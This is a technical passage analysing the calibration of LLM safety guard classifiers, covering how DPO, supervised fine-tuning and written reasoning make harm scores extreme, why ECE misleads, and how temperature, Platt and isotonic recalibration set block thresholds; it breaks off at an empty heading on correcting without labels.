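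*TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) reports better calibration after DPO, but it measures the confidence of a separate verifier and a judge model, not the token probabilities of the tuned model. Its figures therefore aren't evidence of what DPO did to those probabilities, and they don't count against the theory. Across reasoning, question answering, summarisation and dialogue, average ECE was 11.2 percent after SFT, 10.1 percent after DPO and 8.7 percent after the paper's own variant of DPO, which gives less weight to unreliable comparisons. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), improved from 0.211 after SFT to 0.198 after DPO and 0.189 after the variant.

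### Flagging errors after DPO

In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) studied a task closer to a guard's. Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct solved school mathematics problems, then checked each answer and ended with a verdict of PASS or FAIL. They trained one copy with DPO to prefer correct solutions and another to prefer correct verdicts, both with a beta of 0.1 and about 119 steps. The counts below are calculated from their percentages and the number of test problems, which was 350 for the first two rows and 250 for the third.

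| Model | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 40 of 59 (67.8%) | 13.4% |
| DPO on solutions | 21 of 47 (44.7%) | 10.2% |
| DPO on verdicts | 19 of 41 (46.3%) | 4.3% |

Nikazad and Ramanujan suggest that preference tuning made the model more confident in its own answers. For the copy trained on verdicts, a shift towards PASS fits the numbers just as well, since that copy also flagged far fewer right answers. If the scores behind the verdicts form two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, the curves are 1.57 standard deviations apart before DPO and 1.62 after, so the ranking was about as good as before. A lower threshold for FAIL would then have caught most of the missed errors. The results include only the printed verdicts, so this can't be checked against the scores.

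The same calculation gives a distance of 1.14 for the copy trained on solutions, which would mean worse ranking. But this copy also solved more problems, and its remaining errors may have been harder to spot.

Each of these percentages is based on few wrong answers. For the copy trained on verdicts, the 95 percent interval for the drop runs from about 2 to 41 percentage points. The result is still a useful warning for guard developers, who could cause the same kind of shift by accident. If "safe" is the chosen verdict in most of the DPO pairs, the guard may learn to favour "safe" in general, which would lower its recall at the default threshold.

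### Nine guards trained on labels

Liu and colleagues measured the ECE of nine guards on public datasets. Three, the two HarmBench classifiers and MD-Judge, classify only responses. Aegis-Guard comes in a defensive and a permissive version. The last column gives Liu and colleagues' reading of the reliability diagrams.

| Guard | Average ECE, prompts | Average ECE, responses | Range over single datasets | Overconfident? |
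|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 22.7% | 9.0–68.1% | yes |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 23.2% | 12.2–34.7% | yes |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 24.0% | 7.6–33.4% | yes |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 22.7% | 26.1% | 8.0–50.5% | no |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 22.0% | 19.4% | 8.2–59.4% | no |
| HarmBench-Llama | n/a | 28.0% | 15.1–52.5% | yes |
| HarmBench-Mistral | n/a | 17.8% | 13.1–25.6% | yes |
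| MD-Judge | n/a | 11.4% | 7.7–17.7% | no |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 18.8% | 4.4–33.8% | yes |

All the averages are above 10 percent, which Liu and colleagues treat as poor calibration. Jailbreak prompts worsened calibration for most of the guards.

Six of the nine guards in Liu and colleagues' study were overconfident, but it would be wrong to blame preference tuning for this. The study describes all nine as instruction-tuned, which means that developers used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a language model on prompts paired with the correct verdict. Some of the guards may have started from a chat model that had already been preference-tuned, but the training that turned them into guards was supervised.

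SFT on fixed labels can cause overconfidence by itself if it runs long enough. Xie and colleagues' SFT run made only about one and a half passes over the data, which may be one reason their model ended so well calibrated. The model was also tested on questions from the same benchmarks as its training data, but that advantage doesn't guarantee good calibration. WildGuard's training data comes from the same collection as the WildGuardMix test set, yet the model's ECE on that set was 19.7 percent for prompts and 15.9 percent for responses.

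Disagreement about what counts as harmful is another likely cause. A guard that is well calibrated for the policy it learned can look overconfident when the labels follow a different policy. WildGuard had an ECE of 5.0 percent on XSTest, which mixes dangerous questions with harmless ones that sound dangerous, and 33.8 percent on OpenAI's moderation dataset, whose labels follow OpenAI's eight categories.

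Some guards also favour one verdict even if the message contains nothing to classify. When the user's message was a single space, WildGuard gave "safe" a probability of 99.5 percent, but the defensive Aegis-Guard gave it only 29.4 percent. Changing the message to the single word "unsafe" cut Llama Guard's probability of "safe" from 75.5 to 18.2 percent. This bias adds a constant to the log-odds, whereas the distortion from DPO multiplies them, so the two need different corrections.

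The prompt averages also depend heavily on two datasets that contain only harmful prompts. On these datasets, every "safe" verdict is a miss, and a guard with low recall gets a very high ECE. Llama Guard's ECE of 68.1 percent comes from one of them.

| Guard | Average ECE, all seven prompt datasets | Average ECE, five mixed datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 19.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 20.7% |
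| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 19.2% |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 22.7% | 19.7% |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 22.0% | 15.5% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 18.1% |

The gap between the best and worst guard shrinks from 14 points to 5, and the permissive Aegis-Guard replaces WildGuard in first place. Much of the apparent progress from Llama Guard to Llama Guard 3 came from better recall on plainly harmful prompts. The overall averages are therefore a weak basis for choosing between these guards.

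### Comparing guard families

*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, presented at ICML 2026, covers 18 guards from the Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian and GuardReasoner families on ten benchmarks, and reports an ECE between 6 and 28 percent before any correction. GuardReasoner was trained with DPO, but the abstract gives a single range for all 18 guards, so it doesn't show whether GuardReasoner is less well calibrated than the others. Even a clear difference would be hard to attribute to DPO, because GuardReasoner also writes out its reasoning before the verdict, and that can make the scores extreme by itself.

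Lek and colleagues do report results by model for the other three families, and for their own LLaDA-Guard. Each result is an average over seven benchmarks that they held out of LLaDA-Guard's training.

| Guard | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 19.8% | 0.183 | 0.64 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 11.9% | 0.119 | 0.40 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 16.1% | 0.166 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
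| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 25.8% | 0.207 | 0.63 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 11.8% | 0.108 | 0.35 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 0.085 | 0.33 |

Calibration varies as much within model families as between them. ShieldGemma's calibration improves from 2 to 9 billion parameters and then gets worse at 27 billion, so size doesn't reliably predict calibration either.

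ECE figures from different papers can't safely be combined. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports an ECE above 48 percent for the ShieldGemma models before correction, several times Lek and colleagues' figure for the 9B model. If that ECE is an average gap between confidence and accuracy, and the models are overconfident throughout, their accuracy was at most 52 percent, about what guessing would achieve on a balanced dataset. A mismatch between the models and the test is a more likely explanation than bad probabilities alone. ShieldGemma judges a text against one policy at a time, so researchers who test it on general harm have to choose how to phrase or combine the policies. Liu and colleagues left it out of their comparison because of this one-policy design.

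None of these studies measures the same guard before and after DPO. A developer could run that test cheaply, because the SFT model still exists when DPO begins. For a guard that answers without reasoning, it takes three steps:

1. Run the SFT model and the DPO model on the same few thousand labelled texts and save both sets of log-odds.
2. Fit a straight line that predicts the DPO model's log-odds from the SFT model's. A slope near 1 means that DPO hardly stretched the scores. At the optimum for a beta of 0.1 and a calibrated SFT model, the slope would be 11.
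3. Compare the log loss and AUROC of the two models, to separate a change of scale from a change in ranking.

If DPO also shifted the scores towards one verdict, the line's intercept would show it.

### What ECE hides

The third step uses log loss because ECE can improve while the probabilities get worse. When a guard's confidence is almost always close to 1, its ECE is close to its error rate. On the yes-or-no task in Xie and colleagues' experiment, the DPO model had an error rate of 10.8 percent and an ECE of 10.5 percent. Any training that makes such a guard more accurate will lower its ECE, even if its scores become more extreme.

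Suppose a guard misclassifies 10 percent of texts and always has a confidence of 0.99. Its ECE is 9 percent and its log loss is 0.47. After DPO, it misclassifies only 8 percent, but its confidence is always 0.999999. Its ECE falls to 8 percent, while its log loss rises to 1.11. An operator with a low threshold would now miss harmful texts that the guard classifies as safe. Before DPO, such a text had a harm probability of 0.01, so a threshold of 0.0099, which suits a cost ratio of 100, would have caught it. After DPO, its harm probability is 0.000001, far below that threshold.

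Llama Guard 4 shows this problem in practice. In Lek and colleagues' results, its ECE is within a point of ShieldGemma 9B's, but its log loss is four times as high. By log loss, it did much worse than a guard that gave every text a harm probability of 0.5, which would score 0.69. Its Brier score, however, is far better than the 0.25 that guard would get. Together, the two scores suggest that most of Llama Guard 4's verdicts were right and the rest were wrong with extreme confidence. As a rough estimate, if nearly all its scores are close to 0 or 1, it was wrong on about 13 percent of texts and gave the correct label a probability of around two in a million in a typical error.

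The choice of bins can also hide errors, because overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin cancel out. If a guard is overconfident in every bin, the choice makes no difference, because the ECE always equals average confidence minus accuracy. Liu and colleagues use 15 equal-width bins, so every confidence above 0.933 falls in the last one. Suppose half the texts in that bin get "unsafe" verdicts with a confidence of 0.94, of which 99 percent are correct, and the other half get "safe" verdicts with a confidence of 0.999, of which 95 percent are correct. The average confidence is 0.9695 and the accuracy is 0.97, so the bin adds almost nothing to the ECE. Yet 5 percent of the texts with a harm probability of 0.001 are harmful. A block threshold of 0.048 falls in the same bin, since a harm probability of 0.048 is a "safe" verdict with a confidence of 0.952. An operator therefore can't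 use the diagram to check the scores on either side of that threshold.

Wrong labels do the most damage at low harm probabilities. Suppose annotators mislabel 3 percent of texts at random, in both directions. Among texts with a 1 percent chance of being harmful, they will label 3.9 percent as harmful, nearly four times the true rate. A perfectly calibrated guard would appear to greatly underestimate harm at the low end. An operator who corrected the scores to fit these labels and set the threshold at 0.048 would actually block texts with a true harm probability of 0.019 or more, which suits a cost ratio of 51 instead of 20. At a threshold of 0.5, the same mislabelling would not affect the decision.

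Even with perfect labels and narrow bins, ECE weights each calibration error by the number of texts affected, regardless of the consequences. Suppose an operator classifies 10,000 texts and assigns a loss of 20 to each miss and 1 to each wrongful block. If 2,000 of the texts score 0.95 but only 80 percent of them are harmful, the mismatch adds 3 percentage points to the ECE. It adds nothing to the operator's loss, because blocking those texts is right at either probability. If another 300 texts score 0.03 but 25 percent of them are harmful, the mismatch adds only 0.66 points to the ECE. But the operator allows all 300, and the 75 misses produce a loss of 1,500, when blocking the whole group would have produced a loss of 225. *ConformalGuard* similarly points out that a method that lowers ECE on average does not guarantee the false-positive rate at any particular threshold.

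A better check is to label texts that score just below and just above the threshold and measure what share are harmful. Near a threshold of 0.048, measuring that share to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 labelled texts. The operator can easily find that many in a large stream of traffic if the guard's scores are spread out, but may have trouble if almost every score is near 0 or 1.

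## What reasoning before the verdict does to the score

GuardReasoner, GuardTrace-VL and several guards trained with reinforcement learning write an analysis before they give a verdict. Their scores tend to be extreme. Preference tuning may contribute to this, but writing the analysis can by itself push the harm probability towards 0 or 1.

### One chain or an average over chains

Call the written analysis a chain. By the time a guard reaches its verdict token, the chain is part of the text it conditions on, so the token's probability is P(unsafe | text, chain). An operator who sets a threshold needs P(unsafe | text), which is an average over all the chains the guard might have written:

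P(unsafe | text) = Σ P(chain | text) · P(unsafe | text, chain).

Suppose that for the question about picking the lock on a shed, 23 percent of the guard's possible reasoning chains support "unsafe" and 77 percent support "safe", and that the verdict almost always matches the chain. The average "unsafe" score across chains is 0.23, but any single output gives a score of about 0.999 or 0.001.

Suppose 230 of 1,000 texts like this one are harmful, and each miss adds 20 to the loss while each wrongful block adds 1. An operator who saw a score of 0.23 on each text would block them all, for a loss of 770. If the guard instead samples one reasoning chain per text, and the chain is unrelated to whether the text is harmful, the operator blocks about 230 texts at random. That misses about 177 harmful texts and blocks as many harmless ones, for a loss of about 3,700. If the guard always writes its most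 likely chain, all 1,000 texts pass and the loss is 4,600.

One remedy is to sample several chains of reasoning and use the share of "unsafe" verdicts as the score. *Program-Aided Reasoners (better) Know What They Know* (2023) describes this method for general models, treating the chain as a hidden variable and the share of sampled answers that agree as the confidence. But k chains can produce only k + 1 different scores. With four chains, the possible scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so a threshold of 0.048 blocks any text with at least one "unsafe" verdict. A text with an average score of 0.2 then gets through 41 percent of the time. With 20 chains, it gets through only 1 percent of the time, but a text with an average score of 0.01, which the operator should allow, is blocked 18 percent of the time.

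Averaging the verdict-token probabilities is better in principle than counting votes. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a sampled yes-or-no verdict as a one-bit version of the token score, with many ties. But when every token score is close to 0 or 1, the average is hardly more fine-grained than the vote count.

The share of sampled chains that reach a given verdict also clusters near 0 and 1. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) sampled four chains from an 8-billion-parameter guard for each item in its training set, and all four verdicts were correct on 85 percent of items. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports that resampling the chain of the 3-billion-parameter GuardReasoner-VL changed 2.5 percent of verdicts on text and 7.8 percent on images.

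Averaging over chains wouldn't make this guard calibrated on text, because its verdicts disagree too rarely for how often they are wrong. If a text's averaged harm probability p is right, two independently sampled verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and a single sampled verdict is wrong with that same probability. A disagreement rate of 2.5 percent should therefore come with an error rate of 2.5 percent. The guard's F1 on text is about 79 percent for both prompts and responses, so it makes more than one error for every two harmful texts it catches. If the harmful texts it caught were a fifth of the data, it would be wrong on more than 10 percent of all texts. Sampling at a moderate temperature probably reduced disagreement somewhat, but most of the gap must come from mistakes that the guard repeats across chains.

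### Why the verdict follows the chain

The training data explain much of this. Sreedhar and colleagues gave a larger model each text and its correct label, and asked it to explain why the label was right. Every reasoning chain therefore supports the label that follows it, so the guard minimizes log loss by giving that label a probability close to 1 after the chain.

That probability is correct for the training chains. Once deployed, the guard writes its own chains, some of them mistaken, and it assigns its verdict token just as high a probability after a mistaken chain as after a correct one. SFT trains a reasoning guard to match its verdict to its own analysis, rather than to estimate how often similar texts are harmful, as a one-word guard learns to do.

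Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, isolated the effect in a different task, judging whether a passage is relevant to a search query. They trained Qwen2.5 base models, which had no preference tuning, using only SFT. One version was trained on about 386,000 labels with reasoning chains, and the other on the same labels without the chains. At 7 billion parameters, the version without chains gave 11.4 percent of passages a score between 0.1 and 0.9, while the reasoning version gave almost none a score in that range. When they replaced the reasoning model's chain with a one-sentence statement that the thinking was finished, its share of intermediate scores rose to 21.4 percent.

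Even models with no special training for the task spread their scores somewhat less after reasoning. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had general-purpose models rate answers from 1 to 9 and measured how widely each model spread its probability over the ratings. A short explanation before the rating cut GPT-4o's average standard deviation from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale. The lost spread held useful information, at least for smaller models. By average rating, Llama-3.1-8B picked the better of two answers 79.3 percent of the time without an explanation and 72.7 percent with one.

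### The same guard with and without reasoning

The best evidence on safety guards comes from *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025). They trained Llama-3-8B for three epochs on GuardReasoner's SFT data, including the reasoning chains, with no DPO stage. They then scored the guard on nine datasets, both with reasoning before the verdict and without it. To skip the reasoning, they started the answer format directly after the prompt, so that the next token had to be the verdict.

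| Measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| AUROC | 0.884 | 0.855 |
| Recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 19.8% | 3.7% |
| Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Recall at a 3% false-positive rate | 54.8% | 32.2% |
| Recall at a 5% false-positive rate | 62.6% | 46.0% |

Reasoning raised accuracy but lowered every other metric. Some of the accuracy gain probably comes from where the threshold lies. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, accuracy rose from 66.6 percent without reasoning to 81.4 percent with it, while AUROC fell from 0.950 to 0.921. The score without reasoning ranked the texts better, but 0.5 was a poor threshold for it.

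The difference matters a great deal when harm is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 texts are harmful, and that each miss adds 20 to the loss and each wrongful block adds 1. Without reasoning, the best of the four capped settings in the table is 3 percent, with a loss of about 1,200. With reasoning, the best is 5 percent, with a loss of about 1,575. An operator who accepts the reasoning guard's printed verdicts gets a recall of 76.9 percent and a false-positive rate of 15.3 percent. The resulting loss is about 1,980, compared with 2,000 for no guard at all.

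Meta's chat version of Llama 3 had already been preference-tuned, and Chegini and colleagues don't say whether they started from that version or the base model. This makes little difference here, because any earlier tuning is present in both columns, which differ only in the reasoning. Together with the Qwen2.5 experiment, this shows that reasoning can polarise scores without DPO.

Training on reasoning chains made the gap much wider. Before fine-tuning, the same Llama model caught 31.8 percent of harmful items at a 1 percent false-positive rate without reasoning and 29.5 percent with it. After fine-tuning, it caught 40.0 percent without reasoning and 13.8 percent with it, which fits the idea that the guard had learned to match its verdict to its own analysis. Fine-tuning isn't the only cause, since some models without safety fine-tuning also had large gaps. QwQ-32B, a model built to reason,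 caught 31.7 percent with reasoning off and 8.1 percent with it on.

Chegini and colleagues also stopped the reasoning after each token and measured the harm probability. For one harmless text, the probability rose from 9 to 99 percent. The average over all false positives also rose steadily, but partly because they had selected texts that ended with a high probability.

### Guards that both reason and have had preference tuning

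In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) compared the released 1-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner, which was trained with DPO, to LeanGuard, a classifier Na trained on the labels from GuardReasoner's training corpus without the reasoning chains. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, LeanGuard caught 44.8 percent of harmful items and GuardReasoner caught 10.1 percent.

These two guards differ in much more than reasoning. LeanGuard is a 395-million-parameter encoder, a network that reads the whole text in both directions and scores it with a classification head. GuardReasoner is a generative model three times the size. Na acknowledges these differences and rests the main argument on a closer comparison, in which one Llama-3.2-1B model learned to give only labels and another learned to write reasoning chains first. Their F1 scores were 81.42 and 81.35. The comparison shows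 that the chains didn't improve the printed verdicts, but it didn't measure recall at 1 percent.

Na's test of DPO has the same limitation. The released guard, trained with DPO, reached an F1 of 82.05, against 81.93 for a run with SFT alone. DPO therefore barely improved the verdicts, but we can't tell from F1 whether it made the scores more extreme. Measuring recall at 1 percent for the SFT-only run would have helped a lot in separating the two effects. The closest substitute is Chegini and colleagues' guard, which had no DPO and caught 13.8 percent with reasoning. GuardReasoner caught 10.1 percent, which is not much lower. This suggests that most of the loss can occur without DPO, though the models and datasets differ.

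DPO may also add little at the verdict token of a reasoning guard. It compares whole outputs, so much of its effect can be to change the wording of the reasoning, and the verdict token is already close to certain before DPO begins.

A later paper by Na, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, compares GuardReasoner-VL with ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter guard for text and images that doesn't reason. ResponseGuard's ECE fell from 4.3 to 1.5 percent after Na rescaled its log-odds by a single constant. When ResponseGuard abstained on its least certain half of cases, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2 to 5.5 percent. An operator could hardly pick out the least certain half from GuardReasoner-VL's scores because, as noted earlier, it gave 99.8 percent of texts a score of zero or one.

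The cause is even harder to isolate here because the two guards have different underlying models, output layers and training objectives. GuardReasoner-VL was also trained by reinforcement learning with no penalty for diverging from the reference model, which in theory is enough to turn the harm probability into a step from 0 to 1. Reasoning and reinforcement learning would produce the same pattern, so we can't separate their effects using Na's figures.

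In both papers, Na argues that the reasoning chain merely justifies a verdict the guard has already reached, because resampling the chain rarely changes the verdict. In the first paper, a majority vote over several chains changed it on 5.08 percent of inputs. But resampling compares one chain with another, so it can't show what the guard would have decided without a chain. Chegini and colleagues made that comparison on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and there the reasoning clearly affected the verdicts. Without reasoning, the model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of them but wrongly flagged 63 others it had previously judged safe.

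Na's other, stronger evidence comes from a simple classifier applied to GuardReasoner's internal state, which gave a harm confidence of about 0.67 both early in the reasoning chain and at the verdict. This suggests that the guard's verdict was largely settled early on, but also that its internal state indicated less certainty than its verdict token.

### Whether the ranking is really lost

Na argues that a change of scale can't explain the fall in recall, because rescaling leaves the order of the scores unchanged. If Na is right, recalibration can't restore a reasoning guard's recall. The argument is valid for the saved scores, but the software may have lost part of the original order by rounding the scores when it saved them.

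Many guards run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with steps of 1/256 between 0.5 and 1. Any probability above about 0.998 rounds to exactly 1. This happens once the log-odds pass 6.2, a much lower point than in 32-bit arithmetic. The format is far finer near 0, so low probabilities of harm stay distinct. Ties form at the top of the scale, where a strict cap on false positives puts the threshold.

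Storing the log-odds instead of the probability, in 32 bits, avoids most of these ties. This isn't enough if the model outputs its logits in bfloat16, because logits between 16 and 32 then come in steps of 0.125. The last layer has to compute the logits of the two verdict words in 32 bits, since converting them afterwards doesn't restore the lost precision.

None of the three papers on guards establishes whether rounding affected its results. Chegini and colleagues normalised the probabilities derived from the verdict tokens' logits, and Na used the probability of the "harmful" verdict token for GuardReasoner, but neither paper states the precision. The ResponseGuard paper used bfloat16 for all runs but doesn't specify whether the scores "pinned at zero or one" were exactly tied or only very close.

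Chegini and colleagues' single-dataset results allow a partial check. At its default threshold, their reasoning guard flagged 6.7 percent of the harmless texts in ToxicChat. An operator could reduce that to 1 percent by keeping a random 15 percent of the flags, which would leave about 15 percent of the original recall. If the scores were useful for ranking the flagged texts, choosing which flags to keep by score should preserve more recall than that.

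| Dataset | Recall at default threshold | False-positive rate at default threshold | Recall at 1%, flags kept at random | Recall at 1%, with reasoning | Recall at 1%, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 88.4% | 6.7% | 13.2% | 27.3% | 63.0% |
| BeaverTails | 71.0% | 14.3% | 5.0% | 8.4% | 30.7% |
| WildGuard, responses | 55.0% | 9.3% | 5.9% | 6.1% | 21.2% |
| SafeRLHF | 52.7% | 23.8% | 2.2% | 1.9% | 13.0% |
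| HarmBench | 89.0% | 44.1% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 21.2% |
| XSTest | 97.4% | 17.9% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 78.2% |

On the last four datasets, the scores after reasoning were no better than keeping flags at random. On ToxicChat, BeaverTails and the three datasets not shown, they were better than random but still far worse than the scores without reasoning.

On the whole, the figures point to a real loss of ranking rather than scores being rounded to 1. With rounding to 1, most of the harmful texts would tie at the top with the harmless texts that the guard had confidently misjudged, and recall would stay at zero until the cap was loose enough to let in the whole tie. But recall at the 1 percent cap was above zero on seven of the nine datasets. On XSTest it was 0.0, 1.3 and 2.6 percent at caps of 1, 3 and 5 percent, so some harmful texts did stand apart at the top, but more than 5 percent of the harmless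 texts scored at least as high as nearly all the other harmful texts. Coarser rounding of the logits could still have done some damage.

The two papers by Na are less informative. Evaluation software often draws a straight line between the available thresholds. A guard whose scores were all 0 or 1, with a recall of 85 percent and a false-positive rate of 8.5 percent, would then appear to have a recall of 10 percent at the 1 percent false-positive cap. GuardReasoner's recall of 10.1 percent could therefore be the result of rounding that erased a good ranking. Recomputing the recall from 32-bit log-odds would show whether it is.

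Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, found that reasoning worsened ranking within a single model, again on search results. They trained Qwen3-8B to give its label twice, once before the chain of reasoning and once after it. The printed labels were identical, but ranking by the logits of the second label was worse. NDCG@10, which scores the ordering of the top ten results out of 100, fell from 72.7 to 68.2 on one benchmark and from 22.0 to 19.5 on another. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct labels brought the reasoning models' accuracy up to that of direct scoring in eight of nine comparisons, but their ranking was still worse in all nine. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that classification depends only on which side of the boundary an item falls, and a chain of words can preserve that while losing the finer differences that ranking depends on.

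Na is probably right that no rescaling can fix a score taken after the chain of thought. But the model still encodes the finer differences between inputs, since the same weights rank them well when the verdict comes before the reasoning.

### Asking the guard to state its confidence

An operator without access to token probabilities can prompt the guard to output a confidence score. Chegini and colleagues prompted QwQ-32B to output a verdict with a confidence score from 0 to 100, and compared this score with the verdict-token probability from the same prompt. The table shows average recall at a 1 percent false-positive rate.

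| Score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict-token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Stated confidence did worse in both modes. Without reasoning, its recall was zero on five of the nine datasets. The two kinds of score ranked the texts similarly, with average rank correlations of 0.86 without reasoning and 0.81 with it. Chegini and colleagues attribute the worse results to the small number of distinct values the model writes. If the model labels 3 percent of harmless texts "unsafe" with a confidence of 95 and none scores higher, a threshold at 95 exceeds the 1 percent cap on false positives, and a higher threshold misses every harmful text with that score.

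Reasoning slightly improved stated confidence but hurt the token score. With the ordinary prompt, the token score after reasoning reached only 8.1 percent, and mentioning confidence in the prompt seems to have improved it. In a separate test, QwQ-32B was told to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90 percent certain. On ToxicChat, this raised recall with reasoning from 21.5 to 40.1 percent, still below recall without reasoning.

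### Getting a usable score from a reasoning guard

The simplest fix is to skip the chain and read the verdict directly, as Chegini and colleagues did. It is also much faster. On one GPU, GuardReasoner-VL took about 10 seconds to write its chain and verdict, while ResponseGuard took 0.07 seconds. Skipping the chain can fail on small models that have learned to answer only after reasoning. When Jedidi and colleagues tested this on a set of difficult searches, skipping the chain improved the 7-billion-parameter model's ranking score from 27.8 to 30.8 but lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's from 15.6 to 11.6. Sreedhar and colleagues avoided this problem by training one guard on equal numbers of examples with and without chains. On standard safety benchmarks, its F1 was 0.847 without reasoning and 0.846 with it.

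Another option is to average the scores given with and without reasoning. Chegini and colleagues weighted them equally and tested the average mainly on hallucination detection, where the model checks whether an answer is faithful to a source document. On questions about Covid research, QwQ-32B's recall at a 1 percent false-positive rate was 26.6 percent without reasoning, 70.6 percent with it and 79.2 percent for the average. On safety, they tested the average only on models without safety fine-tuning, and the benefit was much smaller.

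| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Average of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B | 21.7% | 3.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 31.8% | 29.5% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.5% | 21.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32.6% | 30.4% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.1% | 24.1% | 33.0% |

Averaging prevented most of the damage in these models, but it rarely beat the direct score by much and still requires a reasoning chain for every text. If a guard's scores after reasoning are all close to 0 or 1, every text with an "unsafe" verdict gets an average of at least about 0.5 and every other text gets at most about 0.5, so the direct score only sorts texts within each group. A harmful text with a "safe" verdict therefore ranks below every harmless text with an "unsafe" verdict, however high its direct score. The average also isn't a calibrated probability, and the operator has to choose its threshold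 from labelled traffic.

Reasoning may still be worth using when the operator writes a new policy. On two benchmarks with policies unlike those in its training data, Sreedhar and colleagues' two-format guard had an F1 of 0.868 with reasoning and 0.855 without. They didn't measure recall at a strict false-positive rate on those benchmarks, so an operator with an unusual policy would need to score a labelled sample both ways before choosing.

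## Recalibrating scores after training

An operator who can't retrain a guard can still recalibrate its scores. The operator uses labelled texts to measure how often texts with similar scores are harmful, then fits a map from scores to those frequencies. The software applies the map to each new score and compares the result with the block threshold.

### Three maps fitted to labels

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression all start from a list of texts, each with the guard's log-odds L and a label.

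Temperature scaling divides every L by a single number, T, chosen to give the lowest log loss on the labelled texts. A T above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found this the most effective correction on most of its datasets, although it was the simplest.

Platt scaling replaces L with aL + b, where the slope a and intercept b come from an ordinary logistic regression of the labels on L. Temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0 and a = 1/T. Some software fits the regression on the probability instead of the log-odds. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses the log-odds because scores that are already calibrated then pass through unchanged, with a = 1 and b = 0.

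Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of harm. It finds the rising step function with the smallest squared error. The usual algorithm sorts the texts by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the lower-scoring group has the higher share of harmful texts. Suppose 4 of 40 texts scoring about 0.02 are harmful, but only 2 of 40 scoring about 0.03. The algorithm merges the two groups and gives all 80 texts a score of 6/80, or 0.075.

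### A worked example

This example uses an invented set of 322 labelled texts, scored by a guard that is overconfident and also leans towards "unsafe". Platt scaling can fit the counts exactly, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Guard's log-odds | Guard's score | Texts | Harmful | Share harmful | After temperature | After Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 0.001 | 130 | 2 | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.015 |
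| −4 | 0.018 | 85 | 5 | 0.059 | 0.103 | 0.059 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 50 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 17 | 16 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The best temperature is 1.85. Platt scaling gives a = 0.46 and b = −0.92.

Temperature scaling improves the high scores but raises the third group's score from 0.27 to 0.37, further from the true share of 0.20. A single temperature either pulls all scores towards 0.5 or pushes them all away from it, so it can't lower both this group's score and the scores above 0.5. It also can't fully correct the fourth group, where half of the texts are harmful, because no temperature can bring a score of 0.88 all the way down to 0.5.

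The next table shows what happens when the operator applies a threshold of 0.048, for a cost ratio of 20.

| Scores used | Guard's own score at which it blocks | True probability there | Cost ratio it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.048 | 0.090 | 10 |
| After temperature | 0.004 | 0.030 | 33 |
| After Platt | 0.011 | 0.048 | 20 |

Temperature scaling overcorrects, leaving the operator about as far from the right cost ratio as before, but in the opposite direction. For example, a text with log-odds of −5 has a true harm probability of 0.038, so the expected cost is 0.76 for allowing it and 0.96 for blocking it. The text is allowed under Platt scaling, but temperature scaling puts its harm probability at 0.063, which is high enough for it to be blocked.

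Isotonic regression would match all six observed shares, since they already rise with the score. But it doesn't determine a value for a text at −5, which falls between two groups, so the software has to interpolate. It is also unreliable for the lowest scores. If none of the 130 lowest-scoring texts had been harmful, isotonic regression would have given them a recalibrated score of exactly 0, and no threshold above 0 would block such a text. Yet zero out of 130 is compatible with a true rate of 2.3 percent, which is enough to justify blocking if a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrongful block.

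### Correcting without labels

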